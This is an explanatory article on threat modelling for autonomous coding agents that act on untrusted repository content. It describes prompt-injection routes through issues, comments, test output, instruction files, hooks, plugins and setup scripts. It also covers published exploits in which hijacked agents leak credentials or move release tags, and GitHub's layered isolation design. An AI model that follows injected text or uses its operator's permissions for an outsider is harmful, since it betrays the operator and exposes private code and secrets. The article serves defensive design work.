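# Threat models for autonomous coding agents that act on untrusted repository content

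## What is an issue-driven coding agent, and what does a threat model for one contain?

An issue-driven coding agent is a program that takes an issue, a written request in a software project's list of open work, and tries to fulfil it by changing the project's code. A language model runs in a loop with tools, reading files, running commands and editing code without anyone approving each step. On many projects anyone may write an issue, so the agent acts on text from strangers while holding permissions that belong to its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and supplies its credentials. A threat model for such an agent is a document in which an engineer works out what the operator could lose, who might attack and by what route, and what must stay true even when part of an attack succeeds.

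### From issue to merged code

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a directory of files with a history of every change. Services such as GitHub host repositories, and each repository's owner decides who may read it and who may write to it. A user who finds a bug files an issue, which has a title, a description and a thread of comments. The issue and its state (such as "Todo" or "Done") are stored in a tracker, such as GitHub Issues or Linear, a separate commercial product.

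Suppose a maintainer, someone with write access to the repository, hands the issue to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent first creates a branch, a parallel line of changes that leaves the main code alone. It then opens a draft pull request, a proposal to merge that branch into the main code, with a page for discussion and review. After that, it begins work and pushes its changes to the branch as it goes. All this happens on a runner, a machine that executes automated workflows, which are scripts the hosting service starts when something happens in a repository, most often to build and test new code. GitHub's system for these workflows is GitHub Actions. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent gets a temporary GitHub Actions environment, where it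 can explore the code, edit it and run the tests.

The agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model only turns text into more text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. The harness sends the task to the model, and the model's reply specifies an action, such as opening a file. The harness opens the file, adds the contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the task is finished. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* concludes that nobody can confidently map in advance the path that data and commands will take, because each result shapes the next action and the same request can run differently each time.

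The agent needs an access token to push changes. This is a secret string that the hosting service accepts in place of a password. Each token has a set of permissions, which the service applies regardless of why the holder is using it. When GitHub's own agent finishes its work, it requests a review, and a person reads the changes and decides whether to merge them. GitHub does not let its agent approve or merge a pull request, and by default automated workflows do not run on the agent's code until someone with write access approves them. Operators who build their own system have to decide on these restrictions themselves.

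### How a run starts

A run may start when a maintainer assigns the issue, when an event in the repository triggers it, or when a separate service finds the issue while polling the tracker. How the run starts determines whether anyone has looked at the issue before the agent does.

When someone has to assign an issue to the agent, that person has at least had a chance to read it first. Only users with write access can set GitHub's agent to work, and the agent never receives comments from anyone else, but the issue itself may still come from an outsider. *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure* (Zhade, 2025) sets out the company's threat model for the agent and treats as an open problem whether the agent's instructions should be attributed to the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it. An assignment is good evidence that a maintainer wants the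 issue dealt with, but much weaker evidence that the maintainer has read all of it.

Event triggers remove even that glance. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, its agent can start when someone opens an issue or pull request, when new commits are added to an existing pull request, or on an hourly, daily or weekly schedule. GitHub offers the feature only in private and internal repositories. By default, it also ignores events from users without write access because an outsider's issue could steer the agent, though a repository's users can opt in to such events. A team that builds a model into its own workflow must write equivalent checks, and some have not. *Security*, a guide from the software firm Software Mansion, cites Saoud Rizwan's February 2026 postmortem on the coding tool Cline. In that incident, an outsider's issue reached an AI workflow with too much authority, and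 a malicious package was eventually published.

An orchestrator is a service that polls for issues, prepares a workspace for each (a directory or container for work on that issue alone) and starts an agent there. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) presents OpenAI's design for one such service, Symphony. Symphony picks issues based on their state, whether other work blocks them and whether there is spare capacity. Its issue record has no field for the author, so anyone who can get an issue into an active state can start an agent. Only staff can do this on a private board, but anyone may be able to on a public tracker.

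### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow the text's author instead of its operator. A hijacked agent is one that follows such text while still holding its operator's permissions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) says he named the problem after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types part of a database command into a field such as a web form and the database runs it. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to produce something its vendor forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, while prompt injection lets an attacker use the operator's tools against the operator.

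Prompt injection is analogous to SQL injection, but the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with placeholders and supply the values separately, so the database never reads a value as a command. This works because a database handles commands and values by different means. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no such division to enforce. The harness joins the operator's instructions, the issue's text and the output of every tool into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model repeatedly computes a likely next token from that sequence and adds it to the end, with no separate mechanism for handling commands.

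Developers can put labels around the issue's text to mark it as data, but the labels are also tokens, which the model processes along with everything else. They can also train the model to give priority to the operator's part of the input. Both measures lower the odds of a successful injection, but neither guarantees protection, since an attacker can rephrase without limit and, as Willison notes, these systems do not do exactly the same thing every time. David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Research is active, so that forecast could be wrong. For someone designing a system now, the prudent course is to follow NVIDIA's rule, "assume prompt injection", and suppose that the attacker controls the model's output and everything that follows from it.

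Security writers also distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls something the agent reads later. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, list files, issues, web pages, emails and tool output as carriers of indirect injection. The distinction is less clear for issue-driven agents, because an orchestrator that copies an issue's description into the opening prompt lets a stranger write part of that prompt.

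### The confused deputy

How much damage a hijacked agent can do depends on the authority it carries, a problem that predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

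The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He calls such a program a confused deputy because it holds authority for one purpose and somebody else gets it to use that authority for another. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users could then hand over only files they already had the right to change.

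A coding agent has the same structure. Its token comes from the operator, its instructions come partly from whoever wrote the issue, and the hosting service checks only the token. The problem is harder to fix in an agent, however. Tymshare's engineers could have repaired their compiler by separating its two authorities, but David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy", because nothing inside the model keeps one party's instructions apart from another's. The fix has to come from outside the model, by limiting the agent's privileges. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent working on a stranger's issue in a public repository could read the public code, comment and propose changes, but would have no access to private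 repositories.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison offers a quicker test for data theft, which is whether an agent has what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone without authority over the agent could have written or changed. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to fetch a secret and send it out. Willison's closest example to an issue-driven coding agent is a GitHub connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching tools to models. That one connector could read public issues filed by strangers, read the user's private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed what it found there.

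The Texas slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, recommend removing one leg of the trifecta, because exfiltration needs all three. An agent that reviews outsiders' pull requests has to read untrusted content, so the operator should remove its access to secrets or the network instead. Software Mansion is less hopeful about this approach for coding agents, because private code is usually what they work on, and egress (network traffic or other output that leaves the agent's environment) takes too many forms to block completely in practice. The firm adds that an agent with no secrets to read can still do work for an attacker at the operator's expense.

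Willison's test for leaks also doesn't cover sabotage. An agent with no secrets and no network access would pass, but it could still write a vulnerability into code that a maintainer later merges. This is presumably why Software Mansion broadens the third condition to include "meaningful side effects".

### The example company

A hypothetical small software company has one public repository and two private ones, all covered by a single access token. Its customers report bugs in a public tracker, where anyone with an account can file an issue or comment on one. An orchestrator polls the tracker every 30 seconds, prepares a workspace for each open issue and starts an agent there, without an employee approving the issue first. The agent can run shell commands of its choosing and download packages (third-party libraries). Once it has a fix, it pushes a branch, opens a pull request, comments on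 the issue and moves the issue to "Human Review", where an employee takes over.

The company is invented, but most of its set-up follows Symphony (Kotliarskyi et al.). Symphony polls every 30 seconds by default, gives each issue its own workspace, typically leaves ticket updates to the agent, and names "Human Review" as a state in which a successful run may end. The company added the public tracker because customers want to see their bug reports, and the shared token because one token is easier to manage than three.

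Together they complete the trifecta. The token gives access to private code, strangers write part of the prompt, and data can leave through a package download, a comment or a pull request on the public repository. Review by an employee cannot stop data from leaving during a download, because the download happens before the ticket reaches "Human Review".

### The parts of a threat model

A full threat model for this company would take many pages, but it has only a few parts. One entry for each part shows what belongs in it.

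| Part | What it records | One entry for the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the operator would suffer from losing, leaking or seeing altered | The source code in the two private repositories |
| Actors | Who can affect the system, and the access each one starts with | A stranger with an account on the public tracker |
| Entry points | Where an actor's data comes in | The description of a new issue |
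| Trust boundaries | Where data or control passes between parts that the operator trusts to different degrees | The step at which the orchestrator copies the issue into the prompt |
| Assumptions | Conditions that the analysis takes as true | Only employees can merge a pull request |
| Required security properties | What must hold whatever an actor sends | No outsider's issue can cause private code to leave the private repositories |
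| Exclusions | Threats that the analysis deliberately leaves out | An employee who misuses access that the company meant to give |

Published threat models are often shorter than this. The Texas slides use an untrusted source, a trust boundary, a dangerous sink (a tool that can change or disclose something) and the assets at risk, which is enough to trace a single attack from start to finish. Zhade names three classes of risk for GitHub's agent: data exfiltration, confusion over who is responsible for an action, and prompt injection. These headings are useful, but exfiltration is an outcome and prompt injection is a way to cause it, so a defence against one may not reduce the other. Listing entry points separately from required properties avoids mixing the two.

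A required property should be worded so that an engineer can test it. For example, "The token used for public issues cannot read the private repositories" is a statement about permissions that an engineer can check in a few minutes, and it is false at the example company. "The agent will ignore malicious issues" is not useful under NVIDIA's rule, because it is a prediction about a model.

A threat model should also state its assumptions, because a security property that rests on a false assumption protects nobody. For example, the security notes of an unofficial fork of Symphony assume a trusted machine, a private copy of the repository, a tracker key limited to the teams and projects it needs, and a dashboard closed to the outside network. Under those assumptions, the notes list malicious issue content and a compromised tracker as threats. Another analyst might reasonably have assumed an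 honest tracker and left out the second threat. Writing the assumptions down lets readers challenge such choices.

Exclusions mark where the analysis stops being valid. Kotliarskyi and colleagues list a multi-tenant control plane among Symphony's non-goals. A tenant is a party whose data and permissions must be kept separate from those of other parties on the same system. This exclusion does not affect a company that runs the design for its own staff. If the company later uses one orchestrator and one token to work for two customers, it is outside what the design covers, even though the code is the same.

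## Who can write what the agent reads?

A coding agent reads issues, comments, labels, source files, test results, error messages and packages, each with its own set of possible authors. To identify the actors and entry points in a threat model, an engineer has to work out who could have written each input and whether the harness passes it to the model as material to work on or as instructions to follow.

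### Actors and their inputs

What people can write depends mostly on their permissions in the repository and the tracker.

| Actor | What this actor can write | How it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an account | Issue titles, descriptions and comments on a public tracker | The opening prompt, or a tool that fetches the issue |
| Contributor without write access | All of the above, plus a pull request's title, description, source files and tests | The review prompt, the files on the runner, and the output of the tests |
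| Collaborator with GitHub's triage role | Labels, in addition to comments | A label may start a run or mark an issue as ready |
| Maintainer | Merged code, instruction files and workflow settings | Every run on the repository |
| Author of a dependency | A package's code, documentation and error messages, and any file the package creates during installation | The agent installs or runs the package |
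| Whoever controls a compromised tracker | Every field of every issue, including its author and state | The orchestrator's regular polling |
| Another agent | Comments, code and hand-off notes | A later run reads them |

Outsiders can propose changes to a public repository without needing anyone's permission. They copy it to their own account (a fork), change the copy and open a pull request. Microsoft (2026) describes how AI review tools read these pull requests, using the example of the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a GitHub workflow. The workflow puts the pull request's changes, title, description and comments into the prompt. It then acts on the model's output, on a runner with access to secrets and tools.

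Some harnesses leave the issue out of the opening prompt and let the agent fetch it with a tool. The text still comes from a stranger, and the model may now mistake it for a message from the tool itself. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code mistook part of an issue's description for a message about a failed read and tried to recover from it.

Test output needs the same suspicion, because whoever writes a test also chooses the message it prints when it fails. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack through these messages on a workflow in which Claude repairs failing tests. When launched from the repository owner's account, the attack got the agent to move a release tag (the name under which users download a version) to unreviewed code in all five runs. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub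 omits information about forks that the workflow needs. Only someone who could already push code to the repository could have used this route. The threat model therefore has to record which actors can reach test output, as well as listing it as an entry point.

An attacker who controls the issue tracker is more dangerous than any single author on it, because the attacker can forge an issue's author and state as well as its text. Checking the author's role then gives no protection.

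### Checking the author of each piece of text

An agent run started by a trusted person can still read text written by strangers. A maintainer may open an issue and ten other people may comment on it, and a check on the maintainer doesn't cover those comments. The harness therefore has to check the author of each piece of text as it builds the prompt. GitHub's agent does this for comments. The example company's orchestrator, which follows Symphony's design, would need an author field in its issue record before it could do so.

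The check also has to test for the right thing. By default, Anthropic's action starts only for users with write access. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security, which sells penetration tests, found that the code for this check also accepted any GitHub App, a kind of automated account. It accepted apps because a repository's administrators normally install them, but anyone can create an app and use it to open issues on public repositories where it isn't installed. In one of the action's two modes, a stranger could use their own app to start a run and then take over the repository. Anthropic fixed the check four days after the report in January 2026.

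Text can also change after the harness has checked its author. RyotaK found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting new issues let any user start it, a setting that Anthropic's documentation marked as risky. An outsider could use that workflow to obtain a token with permission to edit issues, wait for a maintainer to file an issue for Claude, and rewrite it before Claude fetched it. The check still passed because a maintainer had created the issue. Anthropic changed the action so that it ignores issues and comments edited after the event that triggered the run.

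That remedy depends on a reliable cutoff time. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, shows how a collaborator with the triage role, who can comment and manage labels but not write code, could move the cutoff. In Jha's test, at 10:01 a maintainer applied the label that starts a run, so the agent should have seen only text from before then. The collaborator commented at 10:02, then removed the label and reapplied it at 10:03. The action checked the maintainer's permission against the original event but took its cutoff from the newest event with the same label, so it treated the 10:02 comment as part of what the maintainer had approved.

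The comment contained a single value and no instructions. The maintainer had asked the agent to copy the latest such value from the thread into a file, and the agent did so, committed the file and pushed it. A model that refused every injected instruction would have done the same, because the request was legitimate, even though the data should never have reached the model.

Jha works for CodeAnt AI, a security vendor, and ran the test on local repositories with fake credentials. An attack would also need a workflow that starts when someone adds a label, a short interval before the run reads the thread, and a task that depends on the added text. Anthropic accepted the report and rated the flaw High (7.5 out of 10). As of 24 August 2026, Jha knew of no confirmed fix.

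Jha's main recommendation is to take the cutoff from the event that authorised the run. An orchestrator could also save the issue and its comments at approval and give the agent only that copy. The example company has no approval step, so its agents read whatever the thread contains when they get to it.

### Instruction files from outsiders

An instruction file is a repository file, such as AGENTS.md, that the harness loads as guidance for the agent. Maintainers use it to tell the agent about a project's conventions, and the harness gives it the same authority as the operator's instructions. This is reasonable while only maintainers can change the file, but an outsider who opens a pull request can add or alter any file on that pull request's branch.

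Isbarov and colleagues studied automatic agent reviews of such pull requests. The workflow copies the contributor's branch, merged with the main code, onto the runner. The harness finds the instruction file and loads it before the model reads any of the contribution. The outsider has then written part of the reviewer's instructions, although no maintainer has merged the pull request. Tools from all three large vendors behaved this way. Google's Gemini CLI loaded GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, OpenAI's Codex collected AGENTS.md files from the directory tree, and Anthropic's action directed Claude to follow CLAUDE.md.

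GitInject, the team's testing framework, runs attacks on live GitHub workflows. Earlier benchmarks simulate an agent's tools, so they omit details of the runner that can determine whether an attack works. For each run, GitInject creates a temporary repository, installs the workflow, submits the attacker's contribution and lets GitHub execute the workflow as usual. It then inspects the outcome and deletes the repository. The team tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows that use tools from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Besides instruction files, the scenarios covered credential theft, manipulated reviews and contributions designed to run up the operator's bill. Each provider's tool was vulnerable to at least one attack that the team classed as high severity.

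In some of the instruction-file attacks, the agent published a credential from the runner. In the others, it did not report a security flaw that the same pull request introduced, because the added file had narrowed its review. Without that file, Claude reported the flaw.

To test whether the file itself made the difference, the team put the same text in the pull request's description. Seven of the nine models followed at least one of the instruction files. In ten of the fourteen comparisons on those seven models, the attack worked from the file but failed from the description. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both instruction-file attacks, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the harness. But the harness alone determines whether a stranger's file is given the operator's authority, and once it is, the model cannot reliably tell who wrote it.

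The study covers only workflows that start without approval. GitHub can hold an outsider's workflow until a maintainer approves it. If the maintainer declines, all of the attacks stop, but if the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same files as before. The team also replaced the Gemini workflow's default trigger with one that gives outsiders' pull requests access to the repository's secrets, an option that Google documents with a warning. The Gemini results therefore apply to a riskier setup than Google's default.

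The setup the team studied is nonetheless easy to find. In September 2026, a GitHub code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's, though the count does not show how many run on outsiders' contributions. The team also adapted two of the Claude attacks to GitLab and Hugging Face, two other hosting services, and the instruction files worked there in every run. The team disclosed the vulnerabilities to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing, and warns that any of the results may have changed since.

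An operator can remove instruction files from an outsider's branch before the agent starts. In the study, stripping all Markdown files, the format of the three files above, blocked the instruction-file attacks but made the agent fail one of the five ordinary review tasks. The vendor also decides which files the agent treats as authoritative. During the study, that set grew from Markdown files to include custom commands and tools in other formats, which the team did not test. An operator's list of files to remove may therefore be out of date after the next release. If the harness took its configuration only from the main branch, operators would not need a list, but the harness would still load a bad file that a maintainer had already merged.

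### Settings, hooks and plugins

An instruction file has to influence the model before it can do harm, but other repository files can make the harness run code directly. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) examines what happens when a developer downloads an unfamiliar repository, marks it as trusted and opens it in a coding agent.

A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set point in a session, such as the start, which makes it the obvious way to run code when a project opens. Since version 0.129.0, OpenAI's Codex has had a second check that skips a project's hooks until the user reviews their exact definitions. The review does not cover the contents of any script a definition refers to.

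The researchers looked for ways to run a repository's code without hooks and found one each in Codex and Claude Code. A project's Codex configuration can define a local MCP server, a program that the agent starts on the developer's machine, and Codex started it as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, which has no equivalent review of hooks, a project's settings could make the harness run a file from the repository in place of Git when it called Git automatically. In both cases, the repository's code ran after the developer had trusted the project but before the first prompt. Nobody approved a command, and the model had not produced any output, so its resistance to prompt injection made no difference.

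Datadog Security Labs belongs to a company that sells a product for protecting coding agents, but it published enough detail for others to repeat its tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers to open only repositories they trust. On that view, developers take on responsibility when they decide to trust a project. Datadog's researchers reply that this decision can be impossible to make well, because a reviewer has to check every place an attacker could hide something. They advise developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. Attackers also give developers plausible reasons to open a project. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that a campaign had disguised malicious repositories as ordinary web projects and as assessments for job applicants.

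At the example company, agents work on the company's own repositories, so an outsider cannot add a hook or a setting just by filing an issue. An outsider could add one through a pull request that an agent opens to test, or through third-party software that writes to the workspace.

Plugins, which add commands, tools or hooks to an agent, are one such kind of software. Every component of a Claude Code plugin inherits all of the user's permissions, and a user who agrees to an installation never separately approves the scripts and servers that the components call (Red Hat, 2026). In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Because of it, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could report installing a reviewed version of a plugin while running different code. According to Trent,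 Anthropic and OpenAI patched the flaw, Microsoft had not fixed it in Copilot at the time of disclosure, and Google left it unpatched when it retired Gemini CLI.

Ordinary packages can also change an agent's configuration. Datadog's researchers cite three malicious packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript libraries, that installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) covers the release of source code for a malware framework that can also use AI agents to stay on a machine. Trent adds that uninstalling the package may not remove such a hook, because it sits in the agent's configuration. If the example company's agents download a package, its author could therefore change the settings that the next session in that workspace loads.

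### A repository with no malicious code

An attacker may not need special files. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a June demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding and reporting flaws in AI systems, which also sells security services. A developer gives Claude Code a link to a public repository and asks it to get the project running. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to use the program, which stops with an error message that names an initialisation step. The agent runs that step, as many people would. A setup script then fetches text from a source the attacker controls and executes it, giving the attacker a command line on the developer's machine with all of the developer's permissions.

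The harmful code was never in the repository, so nobody could have found it by reading the files. But the repository does contain a script that runs whatever it downloads, and a careful reviewer could object to that on sight. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they conclude that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The reviewer still could not tell what the script would run later, because the attacker can replace the downloaded text at any time without changing the repository.

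Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will execute, including anything it fetches. This would help a developer who is watching the screen, but an orchestrator's agents run unattended. Their operator would need a rule that stops such commands, or a workspace where the commands can do little damage. The account describes one successful attack chain and doesn't say how many attempts were made, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

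Setup notes and error messages are therefore untrusted inputs whenever the agent works with someone else's project. The example company's agents could come across a project like this through a bug report whose author claims the fault appears only when the two programs run together.

### Hidden text on GitHub

Most of the attacks so far come from researchers' tests. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for real examples of text that GitHub does not display to human readers but that an agent receives in full. Both work at Radware, a security company, and they published every finding with a note explaining its classification.

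The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub between June and September 2026, about 95.1 million items. To cover earlier activity and comments, they added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a partial public record of activity on the site. They also examined READMEs, the introductory files on repositories' front pages, from the two million repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks) and from 250,000 new ones.

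About 4.9 million of the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments contained hidden text, nearly all of it unrelated to agents. Two language models reduced these to 13,141 candidates. Of those, 7,890 consisted entirely of text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates, so the person who posted the item had not written it. Nakibly and Babo reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, or about 16 per million items, from 435 repositories. They grouped these by use into four categories.

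| Use | Findings | Purpose | Who posted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration | 1,519 | Coordinating or instructing a project's own agents | Owners, members, collaborators and project leads in 94% of cases |
| Content override | 374 | Steering what an agent writes, often the language or tone of a team's AI reviewer | 181 by contributors, 132 by owners, members or collaborators, 29 by accounts with no link to the project |
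| Defensive | 345 | Keeping agents away from parts of a pull request, or making them identify themselves | 150 by contributors, 146 by owners, members or collaborators, 34 by accounts with no link to the project |
| Attack | 43 | Turning someone else's agent against that person's interests | 30 by outsiders, 13 by repository owners |

Some contributors posted defensive text from the project's template instead of writing their own. Three projects wrote 69% of the defensive text in the June-to-September collection.

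Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim, because a sentence that is configuration when a maintainer writes it can be an attack when an outsider does. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts new issues. Nine of these named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the project's workflow first. Repository owners made 13 attacks, 11 of them from a single account that had filed bait issues in its own repositories for any agents that came to work on them. In another four attacks, maintainers of the most-starred repositories used their READMEs to target visitors' agents. A company whose agents read other projects' documentation therefore has to count those projects' maintainers as possible attackers.

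One attack in 3.3 million items is a low rate, and six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour, so some may have been tests. In the study's offline trial, only one of five current models carried out any of the attacks. But the study counted only hidden text in issues, pull requests, comments and READMEs. It left out visible text, source code and instruction files, so it does not measure how often anyone tries the route that GitInject tested. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, because closing an issue does not delete its text.

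The most common use of hidden text, markers that projects' agents leave for one another, may become the larger problem. Agents use these markers to claim a task, hand over work or record a decision, and the rate of markers in new issues and pull requests grew fivefold between June and September. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, and 47 of the markers in the study recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real marker, but they did not examine whether the software that reads the markers checks who posted them. They advise projects to accept markers only from their own bots and trusted accounts, and to strip only the hidden text that outsiders wrote. The example company's agents comment in the same public threads as its customers, so an agent that relies on an earlier agent's note must check which account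 posted it.

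## Where do the trust boundaries lie?

An agent that fixes bugs for strangers has to read some text written by strangers, even if its operator vets authors carefully. A threat model therefore has to trace that text through the system and record what it can affect at each step. A trust boundary is an enforced boundary if ordinary code, permissions or isolation uphold it regardless of what the model outputs.

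### From the tracker to the build system

At the example company, a customer's issue passes from the tracker through the orchestrator into the agent's prompt. The model's replies become tool calls, which change files and run commands in a workspace on the company's server. From there, the agent can reach the network, the repository and the tracker. The agent's code ends up in a pull request, and the build system (the workflows that compile and test proposed code) runs it.

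| Crossing | What crosses | What could be hostile | What can enforce the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker to orchestrator | Issue records, with their identifiers, text, labels and states | Any field a stranger can fill in, or every field if an attacker controls the tracker | Code that checks each field's format and the permissions of whoever triggered the run |
| Orchestrator to prompt | The issue's title, description and comments | Instructions meant for the model | A filter that removes untrusted authors' text beforehand |
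| Model to tools | The names of tools and the arguments for them | All of it, once the model has read untrusted content | A harness or gateway that allows only listed tools and checks their arguments |
| Workspace to host | File access and running programs | Any command the agent chooses, and any code in the repository or its packages | A container or virtual machine |
| Agent to network | Requests going out and responses coming back | Requests that carry private data, and responses that contain new instructions | A firewall that the agent cannot change |
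| Agent to repository and tracker | Branches, pull requests, comments and state changes | Any of these writes | The token's permissions, or a separate component that holds the token |
| Pull request to build system | Source code, tests and build settings | All code from an outsider or a hijacked agent | A build with no secrets and a read-only token |

The prompt is the weak point because no code can stop the model from acting on untrusted text once it is there. Any filtering has to happen before that, and the other five boundaries have to hold even if the attacker controls everything the model outputs.

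A workspace that is just a plain directory does not confine the agent. The agent starts there, but its commands can open any file that its user account can open, which may include the workspaces of other issues and the orchestrator's own settings. A container or virtual machine enforces its limit from outside the agent, so the limit applies to any command the agent runs.

### Two failures that start from one issue

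Suppose the orchestrator names each workspace directory after the issue's identifier. The tracker normally generates these identifiers, but an attacker who controls the tracker could supply one that the operating system reads as a path to somewhere else on the disk. The orchestrator would then create or delete files outside the directory meant for workspaces, without any involvement from the model. Engineers can prevent this with two testable checks, one that the identifier contains only harmless characters and one that the finished path stays inside that directory.

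Now suppose the identifier is valid, but the description contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. Every piece of ordinary code still does what its programmers intended. The orchestrator creates the right directory and copies the description correctly. When the model outputs a request to read the file, the harness opens it because the agent has permission, and the tracker accepts the comment because the token is valid.

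Fixing the first failure therefore leaves the second open. Code can check an identifier's format, but a description is free text, so a filter would have to tell a bug report from an attack by its meaning. Legitimate bug reports are also full of instructions, such as the steps to reproduce a fault. Restricting the agent doesn't fix the first failure, because that failure occurs in the orchestrator, which acts with its own permissions before the agent starts.

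Both can also occur in the same function. OSV's *GHSA-2763-cj5r-c79m* (2026) describes a vulnerability in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10. The framework passed input from workflow definitions and model-generated tool calls to the operating system's command line in a way that let attackers add their own commands. Handling the input correctly would prevent this, but a hijacked model with access to the same tool could still request a harmful command in valid form.

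### Why workflow automation uses one trust domain

A conventional workflow is a list of steps that a maintainer wrote or chose in advance. On GitHub Actions, all of them share one trust domain by default, so each step can read the files, settings and credentials that the others use. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes how the company secures agents on this system, calls the arrangement a feature for deterministic automation. One step can compile a program, the next can test it in place, and a third can read the credential it needs to publish the result. Isolating the steps from each other would slow the work and mostly protect the maintainer from code the maintainer already trusts.

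That trust is sometimes misplaced even without an agent. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March, the company removed Trivy, a third-party vulnerability scanner, from its own agent project after the discovery of a supply chain compromise, an attack that reaches users through a component they depend on. Still, a maintainer can inspect a fixed list of steps and choose which components to accept.

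A coding agent chooses its steps as it runs, so they can't be listed in advance. In a shared trust domain, a hijacked agent with a command line could search configuration files, login keys, logs and the state of other running programs for credentials. It could then upload what it found or hide it in a public comment. GitHub kept the runner and its existing workflow system, but divided the runner into parts with less trust between them.

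### The adversary and the three layers in GitHub's design

GitHub released GitHub Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June 2026. A maintainer describes a task in a Markdown file with a block of settings at the top, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. The workflow can use Copilot, Claude or Codex as its agent. GitHub has published a threat model for the system and a draft specification for the part that writes to repositories, so an operator can compare the design with the table above.

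GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes an adversary who can take over any untrusted component, such as the agent's container, and make it do anything its privileges allow. The adversary may then try to read or corrupt other components, misuse the channels the design provides, communicate over others, or confuse the workflow's control logic by departing from the expected sequence. This adversary is stronger than someone who can only write a persuasive issue. The design has to withstand arbitrary code inside the agent's container, so it matters little whether the code came from an issue, a package or a test.

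GitHub assumes the hardware and cryptography are sound. It also excludes side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing, and covert channels, which carry messages through something not meant for communication. This exclusion covers a hijacked agent that encodes a password in the intervals between permitted requests. Most operators can accept that, since such an agent usually has easier ways to send data out, but an operator with very valuable secrets cannot rely on the design to stop it.

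The defences form three layers, and each limits the damage when a layer above it fails.

| Layer | What it contains | What it controls | What it does not protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The runner's virtual machine, its kernel and container software, and three privileged containers | Access to memory, the processor, the host and the network | Flaws in any of those parts or in the hardware |
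| Configuration | The compiler, firewall rules, tool settings and the distribution of tokens | Which components load, how they connect and what privileges they have | Mistaken or overly broad settings, and misuse of a permitted channel over time |
| Planning | The division of a workflow into stages, and the rules for passing data between them | Which components are active at each stage and what may happen to their output | Failed isolation, tokens with too much access, and badly defined stages |

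The layers depend on each other, as a token with too much read access shows. If the example company adopted this system but gave the agent's tools its shared token, the containers would isolate the agent correctly and the stages would run in order. The agent could still read both private repositories, because the configuration permits it. GitHub describes tokens as imported capabilities that limit what a component can do to the outside world. This is close to Hardy's sense of "capability", and it leaves the operator responsible for choosing narrow tokens.

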